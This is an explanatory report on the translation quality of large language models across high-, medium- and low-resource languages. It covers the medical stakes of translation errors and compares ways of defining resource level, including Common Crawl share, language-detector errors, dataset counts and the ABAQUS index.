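# Translation quality of large language models in high-, medium- and low-resource languages, and how resource level is defined

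## Language models as translators, and what equal quality means

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. For decades, systems built only for translation did this work. Large language models, the general-purpose programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do a good deal of it too, translating text when a user asks. These models can write in many languages, but their developers have far more training text in some than in others. Researchers call the amount of usable data for building language technology in a language its *resource level*, and usually sort languages into high, medium and low. Spanish and Chinese are high-resource by any definition. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which millions of people speak, usually count as low-resource, though the cut-off differs between studies. Researchers still disagree about whether people who need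 those languages get worse translations, and in what sense they are worse.

### How a language model comes to translate

A dedicated translation system learns from *parallel data*, texts paired with their translations. Training adjusts the system until its output is close to the human translations. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that Google Translate started in 2006 with statistics on words and short phrases and moved to neural networks in 2016. It now also uses Google's Gemini models, so translation systems and language models are no longer clearly separate.

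Developers train a language model on trillions of words, many of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation regularly extends. The model learns to predict each *token* (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. This training does not require explicit instructions to translate, but some web pages contain the same text in two languages, such as an advert for a flat in Toronto written first in French and then in English. A model predicts the English text better if it uses the French text, so translation is a special case of prediction.

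In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data of PaLM, a Google language model, for text that paired English with any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the training passages mixed two languages, and only 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation, but those still yielded more than 30 million translation pairs. They called this *incidental bilingualism* because nobody had put the pairs there on purpose. The number of passages in a language correlated strongly with the number containing translations (r = 0.94), so a language with little text of its own tends to have little parallel text as well.

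In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much bilingual pages contribute to translation. They trained small models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish web text, once with the ordinary corpus and once without the documents that mixed languages, about 2% of the total. Without those documents, average BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents, roughly 0.3% of the corpus, raised it to 20.2, but restoring only pages that merely mix languages, such as forum threads, raised it to just 12.4. In one example, the model trained without bilingual text translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" into fluent German but left out "immediately".

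Those models had 1.35 billion parameters, and larger models seem to depend less on translation pairs. When Briakou and colleagues removed the pairs from the training data of smaller PaLM models, translation from high-resource languages into English dropped by 7.4 BLEU points at one billion parameters and by about two or three at eight billion. Timing also matters, since in *Just Go Parallel* (2025) a model that received all its parallel data at the start of training lost the ability to translate once that data ran out.

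Most of what a model learns about a language comes from text in that language alone. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on nine languages with no parallel data added on purpose and saved a copy every 185 million tokens to see when translation emerged. Early on, the model mostly copied, either repeating the source word or keeping its first letters and finishing with the wrong word. For example, it translated German *irrtümlich* (mistaken) into French as *irréparable*. It began to translate words that share no tokens with their counterparts only after about 11 billion tokens of training, and by the end it got 32% of the test words right.

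*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that fully trained models translate through a shared internal representation. The earlier layers turn the source sentence into features that belong to no particular language, and the later layers produce the target language from those features. If that is right, skill in each language separately should predict translation quality, and the particular pair should add little. Brinton and colleagues tested this on two eight-billion-parameter models and 18 mostly European languages. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test in the two languages explained 74% of the variation in BLEU for one model and 51% for the other, and adding a term for the language pair explained almost no further variation. Further training on text in one language alone also produced much of the gain that parallel documents brought. These results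 are compatible with the collapse that Shao and colleagues saw, because Brinton and colleagues' claim covers only fully trained models, and they allow that parallel text may be needed earlier in training for the shared representation to form.

The target language mattered far more than the source. Average BLEU varied 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages in one of the two models, and 3.9 times as much in the other. Some of that may be an artefact of BLEU, which rewards exact wording. But Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), a Meta team that built a translation system for more than 1,600 languages, report the same imbalance on a much larger scale in *Omnilingual MT*. They found that general models can often interpret a poorly documented language but fail to write it, which is what a patient who reads only that language needs them to do.

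A language model translates when a user asks it to. Balashov, VanHorn and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Analytics for Freelancers II*, tried 11 prompts on eight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They chose one that names the target language, states that the readers are experts and requests the translation with no commentary. Researchers also often put a few example pairs before the sentence to show the model the pattern to continue. The wording can matter a great deal. When Briakou and colleagues labelled the desired output with the language's own name ("Français:" rather than "French:"), the share of PaLM's sentences in the right language rose from 69% to 99% for low-resource languages. They defined low-resource languages by the number of passages in PaLM's training data.

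Some dedicated translation systems still match or outperform general language models. Balashov and colleagues tested both kinds on more than a thousand sentences from a guide to living with paralysis, and found that the top commercial translation services did better than GPT-5.2, a leading general model at the time. Alastruey and colleagues report that their specialised models, with one to eight billion parameters, match or beat a general model with 70 billion.

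### Who relies on the translations

Yao reports that more than a billion people use Google to translate about a trillion words each month. The most common phrase in the month of the service's twentieth anniversary was "thank you", and mistranslating it does little harm.

Translation errors are riskier in medicine, where some physicians already use AI translation. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 18% of the US physicians who answered the question said they use AI translation services in their practice, up from 14% in 2024. Among physicians who considered such services relevant to their work, 57% used them already or expected to within the year. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27.3 million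 US residents prefer a language other than English, and that professional translation is expensive and often unavailable when a patient is about to leave hospital. A research group cited in MiGAZIN's *Sprachbarrieren im Gesundheitswesen gefährden die Patientensicherheit* (2026) estimates that language barriers affect a tenth of all patient contacts in Germany, and wants politicians to stop relying on children and cleaning staff as interpreters.

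A bad medical translation is hard to catch because the doctor cannot read the translation and the patient cannot read the original. Fluent writing makes errors even harder to notice. In *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, a review of recent research, Briva-Iglesias (2026) warns that a system may write highly readable discharge instructions but get the dose wrong. Evaluators commonly check a system's output by comparing it with a *reference translation*, which is a human translation of the same text, or by using *back-translation*, which means translating the output back into the source language and comparing the result with the original. Back-translation doesn't require anyone who reads the target language, but it can miss an error that the second translation happens to correct.

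### Three senses of equal quality

A hospital that promises its Haitian Creole speakers translations as good as those its Spanish speakers get could mean several things. The easiest to measure is **equal average quality**, which means that the mean score over many translations is the same in both languages. Most published comparisons are of this kind. But for a patient reading one leaflet, what matters most is whether that leaflet contains a dangerous error. **Equal risk of a serious error** is therefore a separate standard, and translations into a language can meet one standard while failing the other.

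Two languages can have the same average quality score but different numbers of dangerous errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital translates 50 leaflets of 20 sentences each into two languages, and an automatic metric scores each of the 1,000 sentences from 0 to 100. In language A, every sentence is correct but a little stiff, and scores 95. In language B, 980 sentences score 96, and the other 20 contain a dangerous mistake, such as a missing "not" or a tenfold dose, and score 46. Both languages average 95, but language A has no dangerous leaflets, while language B has 20 out of 50 if each mistake falls in a different leaflet.

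The example also assumes that the metric penalizes the dangerous sentences heavily. It might not, because a sentence that has lost its "not" otherwise matches the correct one almost word for word. If the metric gives such sentences 90 instead of 46, language B averages 95.9 and scores higher than language A. Anyaegbuna and colleagues concede that scores of the kind they used may miss an invented dosage or an instruction that has changed from "do not take" to "take".

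Briva-Iglesias proposes that evaluators weight errors by their likely clinical consequence, report results for each language and dialect separately, and test whether patients understand the text and act on it correctly. This is expensive because serious errors are rare, so estimating their frequency requires checking a lot of text. If one sentence in 1,000 contains a serious error, a bilingual reviewer who reads 200 sentences will find none about four times in five. If five sentences in 1,000 do, the reviewer will still find none more than a third of the time. Finding no serious errors in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Reviewers are also hardest to find for low-resource languages, where measuring the error rate matters most.

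**Equal access** concerns what people can actually get, including which languages a service covers and how much it costs. Google Translate handles almost 250 of the world's about 7,000 languages, and by Google's count these reach 95% of the world's population. A service can therefore reach nearly everyone in some language while leaving out nearly all languages. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may need many more of them for a sentence in one language than for the same sentence in English, which can make that language more expensive to use. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a multilingual benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for comparing models), measures this tokenizer efficiency alongside translation quality.

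Access also depends on having someone who can correct the mistakes. If a clinic has a Spanish-speaking nurse who looks over every leaflet but nobody who reads Haitian Creole, Spanish speakers are better protected even when the raw translations are equally good. Briva-Iglesias fears a two-tier system, in which hospitals adopt translation tools because they work well in the dominant languages and leave speakers of other languages with a worse service. He connects this to the "inverse care law", a 1971 observation that good medical care tends to be least available where people need it most. He asks for explicit quality thresholds below which a tool should not replace professional translators.

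The demands can conflict. Suppose a model translates into some language noticeably worse than into Spanish. By the standard of average quality, that is inequitable. But if the alternative for patients who speak that language is a ten-year-old interpreting for a parent, or no translation at all, the same model may narrow the gap in access, provided its errors are not dangerous. Whether the model is equitable therefore depends largely on whether one compares it with a professional or with what the patient would otherwise have had.

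Studies from 2026 disagree on whether translation quality is lower for low-resource languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had frontier models (the most capable general models of the time) translate patient leaflets into eight languages and detected no difference in preserved meaning between high- and low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues tested harder sentences in 30 languages and found a steep decline. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) also reports a steep decline, using its own benchmark. The low-resource languages in the leaflet study were Tagalog and Haitian Creole, whereas Burkert and colleagues also included Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan.

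## Classifying languages by their share of Common Crawl

The quickest way to give a language a resource level is to look up its corpus share, the percentage of Common Crawl's pages that are in that language, which Common Crawl publishes. Anyaegbuna and colleagues did this for their leaflet study, classifying languages with a share above 1% as high-resource, between 0.1% and 1% as medium-resource, and below 0.1% as low-resource. That put Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese in the high class, Korean and Arabic in the medium class, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole in the low class. However, researchers use several versions of this rule, and the shares come from a program that sometimes misidentifies a page's language.

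### Where the thresholds come from

Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT in 37 languages a few months after its release. Lai and colleagues credit Bang and colleagues, who had evaluated ChatGPT earlier, with the idea of sorting languages by Common Crawl share. The reasoning was that Common Crawl supplied most of the training data for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, so a language's share of the archive was a fair guide to how much of that language the model had been trained on.

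Lai and colleagues' 2023 version has four classes. They call a language low-resource only if its share of Common Crawl is between 0.01% and 0.1%, and *extremely low-resource* if it is below 0.01%. Of their 37 languages, 12 were high-resource, 11 medium, nine low and five extremely low (Swahili, Punjabi, Kyrgyz, Odia and Assamese). Anyaegbuna and colleagues kept the upper two boundaries but merged everything under 0.1% into one class, leaving three.

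Each boundary is a tenth of the one above it. Lai and colleagues give no reason for these values when they set out the rule, and their seven test tasks, which included question answering and summarisation, did not include translation. The thresholds were therefore not based on observed drops in translation quality. Tenfold steps do make sense if quality follows the logarithm of the share, and Burkert and colleagues later found that translation quality roughly does.

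Other researchers also classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, but use different classes. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) has only two, divided at 0.1%. Korean, Swedish and Danish are therefore high-resource there, although Lai and colleagues classed Korean and Swedish as medium. Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, cite both Bang and Lai for their choice of languages, and discuss English, French and Spanish as high-resource, Arabic and Hindi as medium and Yoruba as low. Without a stated cut-off, a reader cannot tell which scheme "low-resource" refers to, and the label is very common. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that researchers had applied it or a similar term to 1,073 different languages in the titles and abstracts of papers.

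Corpus share also has little to do with how many people speak a language. Lai and colleagues list Hindi with 602 million speakers and 0.16% of Common Crawl, and Dutch with 30 million speakers and 2.06%. Tamil has more speakers than Italian but is low-resource under every version of the rule.

### How Common Crawl counts a language

Common Crawl releases its archive in separate crawls of about two billion pages each, such as CC-MAIN-2026-12 for March 2026. Common Crawl runs every HTML page through Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), which can recognise 160 languages (Common Crawl, 2024). CLD2 is a *naive Bayes* classifier. It scores how typical each piece of a text is of each language, adds up the scores, and picks the language with the highest total. It can return up to three languages for a page, but the published shares count only the first.

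A clinic in Manila might put vaccination advice on its website in English, with the same advice in Tagalog underneath. If CLD2 returns English first, the page counts only towards English. Yet the small models of Shao and colleagues learned to translate mostly from parallel pages like this one.

A language that CLD2 cannot detect has no measured share of Common Crawl. In *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, García Romero (2023) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list about a dozen such languages, including Ewe, Luo and Krio. CLD2's code includes their names, but its developers seem never to have trained it to detect them. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, ran CLD2 on a Bible passage in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, and it labelled the passage Akan, another language of Ghana. Pages in an undetected language can thus be counted under a different one. Nagel also tested Montenegrin,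 which CLD2 labelled Bosnian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic.

Another participant in the thread pointed out that CLD2 detects Punjabi only in Gurmukhi, the script used in Indian Punjab, and not in Shahmukhi, the script used in Pakistan. Lai and colleagues give Punjabi 113 million speakers and a share of 0.0061%, which makes it extremely low-resource. If that share came from CLD2, it leaves out pages in Shahmukhi.

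### Page counts for the March 2026 crawl

The March 2026 crawl contains 1.97 billion pages (Foppiano and Vaughan, 2026, *March 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*), so a share of 1% is 19.7 million pages, 0.1% is about 2 million, and 0.01% is 197,000. Burkert and colleagues list the shares of their 30 benchmark languages in this crawl, which can be converted to rough page counts in the same way. German, for instance, has 5.98%, or about 118 million pages. The last three columns of the table apply the three versions of the rule.

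| Language | Corpus share | Pages (approx.) | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 118 million | High | High | High |
| Korean | 0.84% | 16.5 million | High | Medium | Medium |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 12.8 million | High | Medium | Medium |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 965,000 | Low | Low | Low |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 197,000 | Low | Low | Low or extremely low |
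| Fijian | 0.0001% | 2,000 | Low | Low | Extremely low |

These counts are probably about a tenth too high, because only HTML pages go through the detector. HTML made up about 90% of the crawl in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers*, an analysis of the archive's index. The Fijian figure is also very imprecise, because Burkert and colleagues give the share to a single digit, so 0.0001% could mean about 1,000 to 3,000 pages.

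Crawls also differ in size. *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.19 billion pages, and *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 2.14 billion. At an unchanged share of 0.010%, Tagalog would have gained about 22,000 pages between March and April without moving closer to the medium class. The rule measures a language's text relative to all the others, so a language can gain pages and still lose share if the rest of the archive grows faster.

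### How often the detector is wrong

Common Crawl's researchers have measured the errors of CLD2 and other language detectors. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than 80 volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, to mark which parts of web pages were in a language they knew. They then tested eight detectors on the resulting 373,230 lines of text in 109 languages and varieties.

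They scored each detector with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. For Tagalog, for example, *precision* is the proportion of lines labelled Tagalog that are Tagalog, and *recall* is the proportion of Tagalog lines that get the label. CLD2 averaged 79.3 on the 68 test languages it covers, but 49.5 over all 109, because a detector scores zero on every language it cannot recognise.

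No other detector scored higher than CLD2 on the languages it covered, although each covered a different set. GlotLID, a newer detector that covers many more languages, averaged 68.6 on 96 of them. CLD2 scored 87.8 over 105 languages on cleaner text (formal, professionally translated sentences), so some of the difficulty seems to come from messy web text.

These averages are approximate. The test lines average 216 characters, and a whole page usually gives a detector more text, so CLD2 may do better on pages than on lines. On the other hand, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing detectors to find the pages, so text that no detector recognises never reached the volunteers. Each language also counts equally in the average, however little text it has. Uzbek has 43,189 lines in the test and Polish has one, so a detector that mislabels that line scores zero for Polish.

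An F1 score does not show whether a language's published share is too high or too low. That depends on how many of its pages the detector misses and how many pages in other languages it wrongly adds:

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

A language detector's *false-positive rate* for a language is the proportion of text in other languages that it wrongly labels as that language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that CLD2's rate averaged 0.2% on a combined test of 76 languages. That rate would matter little for German, adding about 0.2 percentage points to a share of nearly 6%. But if CLD2 wrongly labelled 0.2% of all other pages as Tagalog, it would mislabel 3.9 million pages, twenty times the total it actually labels as Tagalog. Its false-positive rate for Tagalog on real web pages therefore cannot exceed 0.010%, far below its test average.

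Even within that limit, the true share could lie on either side of a boundary. If the detector finds 80% of the real Tagalog pages and never labels anything else as Tagalog, the published 0.010% corresponds to a true share of 0.0125%, and Tagalog is low-resource under the four-class rule. If the detector finds the same 80% but mislabels five in every 100,000 other pages as Tagalog, those mistakes account for half of the published share. The true share is then about 0.006%, and Tagalog is extremely low-resource.

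Language identifiers sometimes mistake English text for a smaller language. In examples from the CommonLID test, GlotLID labelled a list of English tags naming football clubs as Banjar, a language of Indonesia, and an English reference to boxing records as Scots. Such fragments, mostly names and numbers, are common on the web. Because so much of the web is in English, even a rare mistake on English pages can add many wrongly labelled pages to a small language's count. CLD2 assigned 41% of the March crawl to English, about 809 million pages. If it labelled one in 10,000 of those as Tagalog, they would make up about 81,000 of the 197,000 pages in the Tagalog count.

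Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 is likely to undercount languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, such as Khmer, Tigrinya, Assamese and Dzongkha. They think it also misses a substantial amount of Arabic, because of the variety of Arabic dialects and the way CLD2 handles the script, but they do not estimate how much. If CLD2 found only 65% of Arabic pages and added no false ones, the published share of 0.65% would correspond to a true share of 1%, the border of the high class.

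### What a count of pages leaves out

Even if the detector never made a mistake, the share of pages would be an imperfect measure of how much a model can learn about a language. It ignores length, so a two-line forum post counts as much as an encyclopaedia article. It includes duplicates, because the archive can contain the same text at several addresses. It leaves out PDF files, although the April crawl contained tens of millions of them. If a health department publishes its Haitian Creole leaflets only as PDFs, those leaflets add nothing to the share of Haitian Creole.

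The count also ignores text quality. Massoud and Ahmadi cite audits of multilingual collections that found poor-quality text to be a bigger problem in lower-resource languages, so raw counts overstate how much usable text those languages have. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that most of the available training data for poorly served languages is religious. A model that has learned a language largely from Bible translations may well write grammatical sentences but lack the words for a blood thinner or a missed dose.

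Common Crawl is also a skewed sample of the web, and the organisation acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. The crawler skips pages that website owners ask it not to visit, and it fetches less from popular sites than their importance would suggest, to avoid overloading their servers. A language whose speakers write mainly on a few large platforms could therefore have a smaller share of Common Crawl than of the web.

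Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what current models are trained on. The argument for using Common Crawl was strongest for GPT-3, because it was that model's main source. Burkert and colleagues defend it for newer models as the closest public stand-in for their training data, but point out that it doesn't reflect other kinds of investment in a language. Maltese has only 0.003% of the March crawl, about 59,000 pages, but it has good translation pairs because of European Union spending. Korean has a smaller share than Czech, but every leading laboratory gives its models extra training in Korean. Burkert and colleagues therefore combine Common Crawl shares with other signals when they classify the languages in their study.

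### Languages near a boundary

A small change in share can move a language to another class. Lai and colleagues gave Vietnamese a share of 1.0299%, the smallest in their high class. A relative fall of 3%, to just under 1%, would have made it medium-resource. Anyaegbuna and colleagues still placed it in the high class, using Common Crawl statistics they consulted in December 2025. Burkert and colleagues did not include Vietnamese, so their list does not show its class in March 2026.

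The shares of 11 of the 15 languages in both the 2023 list and the March 2026 list changed by more than 3% in relative terms. Indonesian rose from 0.80% to 1.10%, moving from medium to high. Kyrgyz rose from 0.0049% to 0.013%, moving from extremely low to low under the four-class rule. Korean rose by almost a third, from 0.65% to 0.84%, but stayed in the same class. A study that copies its classes from the 2023 list instead of looking up current shares will therefore put some languages in the wrong class.

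The low class has no lower limit, so it can cover a much wider range than the medium class, which spans a factor of ten, from 0.1% to 1%. Under the three-class rule, the low class includes Bengali (0.093% in 2023), Tagalog (0.010%) and Fijian (0.0001%). Tagalog has about a hundred times as many pages as Fijian, a ratio almost as large as that between German and Tamil, which every version of the rule puts in different classes. If quality follows the logarithm of the share, a result for Tagalog is a poor guide to translation quality in Fijian.

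The four-class rule separates some of these languages, but Tagalog's share is very close to the 0.01% boundary. Anyaegbuna and colleagues describe both Tagalog and Haitian Creole as having less than 0.01% of Common Crawl, which would make both extremely low-resource under Lai and colleagues' rule. Burkert and colleagues give Tagalog's share as 0.010%, rounded to three decimal places, so it could belong to either class. They did not test Haitian Creole, and Lai and colleagues did not list it. If its share is below 0.01%, as Anyaegbuna and colleagues report, a crawl the size of March's would contain fewer than 197,000 pages in Haitian Creole, but its share could be close to Tagalog's or much closer to Fijian's.

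## Other ways to define resource level

Some languages with few web pages have plenty of other resources that developers can use, such as translated books, dictionaries and hand-annotated datasets. Several research teams therefore define resource level by something other than corpus share, and the same language often has a different level under different definitions.

### Datasets and Wikipedia pages

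*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known classification, which sorts almost 2,500 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. It uses two counts for each language. The first is the number of labelled datasets in the catalogues of two organisations that distribute language data. Labelled datasets contain text or speech that people have annotated for some purpose, such as sentences with their translations. The second is the number of Wikipedia pages, which the paper uses as its measure of unlabelled text. The classes are regions drawn on a plot of the two counts, without numerical cut-offs.

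| Class | Name | Typical data | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 2,191 | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | 222 | Fijian, Cherokee |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | 19 | Maltese, Zulu |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much plain text, too little labelled data | 28 | Indonesian, Hebrew |
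| 4 | The Underdogs | Nearly as much plain text as class 5, less labelled data | 18 | Korean, Vietnamese |
| 5 | The Winners | Large amounts of both | 7 | English, Spanish |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages, and about a billion people speak them. Resources differ widely even between languages with similar numbers of speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The first had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while the second had 5,500 articles and two datasets.

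A dataset counts as one unit however large it is. Joshi and colleagues count this way because tasks need very different amounts of data. A translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, whereas a question-answering system can manage with about 100,000 examples. They assumed that each dataset represents a roughly similar amount of work. A dataset of ten million translated sentences therefore counts the same as one of a few thousand annotated sentences, so the class is a better guide to how much attention researchers have paid to a language than to how much a model could learn from its data.

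The classes also predate today's language models. Burkert and colleagues used them only as a secondary check because they think several languages have moved up since 2020. Their example is Khmer, which Joshi and colleagues put in class 1. Khmer is Cambodia's only national language and has good software support, and English does not crowd it out on the web.

### Translated sentences

Parallel data is arguably the most relevant resource for translation. In their work on 1,600 languages, Alastruey and colleagues define a language's resource level by the number of parallel documents they have for it, most of which are single sentences with their translations.

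| Level | Parallel documents |
|---|---|
| High | More than 50 million |
| Mid | 1 million to 50 million |
| Low | 40,000 to 1 million |
| Extremely low | 1,000 to 40,000 |
| Zero | Fewer than 1,000 |

The line at 1 million comes from Meta's earlier translation system, No Language Left Behind (NLLB), which covered 200 languages and classed them only as high-resource (above the line) or low-resource (below it). Alastruey and colleagues wanted levels that match translation quality, so they had one of their models translate Bible verses for 1,560 languages and plotted the scores against the number of parallel documents. Quality improved clearly above 1 million documents. They saw another change at about 40,000, roughly the size of a Bible plus one more source of translations.

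The Common Crawl thresholds were not based on such a test. But Alastruey and colleagues placed their boundaries where quality changed, so a later finding that quality is lower below those boundaries partly follows from how they were chosen. Their test also covered only religious text.

Some languages did not fit the pattern. Several with fewer than 1,000 parallel documents had good translations, probably because they closely resemble a high-resource language and the model could apply what it had learned from that language. More rarely, a language with over a million documents had poor translations. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the data was low-quality or one-sided, or that the model's tokenizer handles the script badly. They also sometimes count data under the wrong language, for instance when a text in an Arabic dialect is labeled only with the general code for Arabic.

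### Words of cleaned web text

*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche et al., 2026), a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, classifies languages by their number of words in FineWeb2, a collection of filtered, deduplicated web text from Common Crawl. A language is extremely low-resource with up to 5 million words, low-resource with up to 2 billion, mid-resource with up to 100 billion, and high-resource above that.

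This avoids two weaknesses of page counts, which ignore page length and include duplicate pages. The tiers are still broad, however, since a language at the top of the low tier can have 400 times as much text as one at the bottom.

Word counts are also hard to compare across languages. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, builds long words out of many parts, and many of these words appear only once or a few times even in a large collection. A million words of Inuktitut therefore give a model fewer repeated examples to learn from than a million words of English. Zamir and colleagues describe their boundaries as indicative and note that a language's structure, script and similarity to better-documented languages all affect how much text a model needs.

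### Institutions, software and investment

Burkert and colleagues group the 30 languages of their benchmark into three tiers of ten, using each language's share of Common Crawl and two scales from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. One scale, Digital Language Support, is based on which of a fixed list of tools exist for a language, from fonts and spellcheckers to machine translation and voice assistants. Its five levels are Still, Emerging, Ascending, Vital and Thriving. The other scale runs from 0 for an international language to 10 for an extinct one, and reflects official status and whether parents pass the language on to their children.

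Tier 1 languages have Thriving digital support, and every major laboratory specifically trains and tests its models in them. Tier 2 languages have strong institutions, Vital digital support and roughly 0.009% of Common Crawl or more, but laboratories do not specifically train and test models in them. Tier 3 languages are weak on several of these signals. The rules are loose. Polish, for example, is in Tier 1 although its digital support is only Vital. Burkert and colleagues say that other divisions are defensible.

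Korean and Arabic are the clearest cases where judgement overrode corpus share. They are in Tier 1 because of the laboratories' investment, while Czech and Indonesian are in Tier 2 despite having larger shares.

Khmer (0.009% of Common Crawl) is in Tier 2, while Kyrgyz (0.013%) and Tagalog (0.010%) are in Tier 3. Burkert and colleagues thought these shares were too close to separate the three languages, and promoted Khmer to Tier 2 because of its institutional and digital support.

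Including investment probably makes the tiers better at predicting how well a model handles a language. But if laboratories work hardest on Tier 1 languages, their work is part of the reason translations in that tier are good, so the gap between Tier 1 and Tier 3 cannot be explained by the amount of text on the web alone.

### A score from 0 to 100

Any set of classes makes two languages just either side of a boundary look further apart than two at opposite ends of the same class. Massoud and Ahmadi avoid this by giving each language a score from 0 to 100. Their index, ABAQUS, covers 8,168 languages and has six dimensions. Three count the multilingual models (out of 11), text corpora (out of nine) and benchmarks (out of nine) that include the language. Two count the grammars and dictionaries that linguists have written about it. The last measures parallel data by combining the number of translated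 sentences, the number of other languages they cover and the number of collections they come from.

Each dimension first gets a value between 0 and 1. For every dimension except parallel data, which has its own formula, this is:

value = ln(1 + count) ÷ ln(1 + maximum)

The logarithm makes the first few resources count most. A language in one of the nine corpora gets 0.30, a language in five gets 0.78, and a language in all nine gets 1. The total is a weighted average of the six values, multiplied by 100. Models have a weight of 25%, corpora and benchmarks 20.8% each, parallel data 16.7%, and grammars and dictionaries 8.3% each. A language with many grammars and dictionaries but no digital resources can therefore score at most 16.7.

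Of the 8,168 languages, 73.6% score below 10, 44% score zero, and only 2.4% score above 50. Benchmarks are the scarcest resource. Only 210 languages appear in any of the nine, so for nearly all languages those benchmarks can't be used to check whether a model said to support the language works in it.

The scores mostly agree with Joshi's classes. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared pairs of languages from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96% of the time. But classes account for only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 range from 0 to 60. Nearly half of the languages in class 0 have at least one digital resource, even though the class is called the "Left-Behinds".

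ABAQUS records whether a corpus includes a language, but not how much text there is or how good it is, so a few hundred sentences of Fijian in a corpus count as much as billions of words of German. Scores also depend on how researchers label data. Malay, which Massoud and Ahmadi list with roughly 250 million speakers, scores only 24 because researchers usually label data from the Malay-Indonesian group as Indonesian, which ranks 11th.

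The choice of weights has little effect on the overall ranking. Massoud and Ahmadi changed each weight at random by up to 50% in either direction, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.989 with the original. However, giving all six dimensions equal weight changed the order almost completely within the band from 10 to 20.

### Does a single score predict translation quality?

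Massoud and Ahmadi tested their index against translations in 807 languages. Three open models translated Bible verses into and out of English. For each language, they averaged the models' chrF scores, which measure how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. They calculated the rank correlation between these averages and the index, which is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

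| Predictor | Rank correlation with translation score |
|---|---|
| Corpora | 0.49 |
| Benchmarks | 0.48 |
| Parallel data | 0.46 |
| Number of speakers | 0.41 |
| Models | 0.37 |
| All six dimensions, weights fitted to translation | 0.37 |
| All six dimensions, default weights | 0.32 |
| Dictionaries | 0.22 |
| Grammars | 0.21 |

A composite of all six dimensions predicted translation quality less well than corpus coverage alone. Fitting the weights to translation reduced those of grammars and dictionaries to almost zero, but raised the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.37. The number of speakers also predicted translation quality better than the composite. Massoud and Ahmadi write that their composite consistently beats simple measures such as population, which is true for reading comprehension but not for translation.

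The 0.49 correlation for corpus coverage also needs some caution. One of the nine corpora, MADLAD-400, is the training data of one of the three models tested. Without MADLAD-400, the correlation falls to 0.33, below those for benchmarks and parallel data. The test also uses religious text, measures wording rather than meaning, and includes none of the leading commercial models.

The result does not contradict the close link between corpus share and quality that Burkert and colleagues report, because corpus share depends on the amount of text, whereas the corpus dimension of ABAQUS depends only on how many collections include the language. The test does undermine the idea of one resource level that suits every purpose. Parallel data was the best predictor for reading comprehension, at 0.69, while benchmark coverage was the best for finding a sentence's translation among many candidates. Massoud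 and Ahmadi recommend the composite for surveying the world's languages and the most relevant single dimension for predicting performance on a particular task.

### Korean, Tagalog and Maltese compared

The table shows where three languages fall under the schemes. It leaves out ABAQUS, which has no classes, and the levels of Alastruey and colleagues, which depend on how much parallel text that group has collected.

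| Scheme | Korean | Tagalog | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl share, four classes | Medium | Low or extremely low | Extremely low |
| Joshi and colleagues, classes 0 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Zamir and colleagues, four tiers (estimated) | Mid or high | Low or mid | Low |
| Digital Language Support, five levels | Thriving | Vital | Vital |
| Burkert and colleagues, Tiers 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

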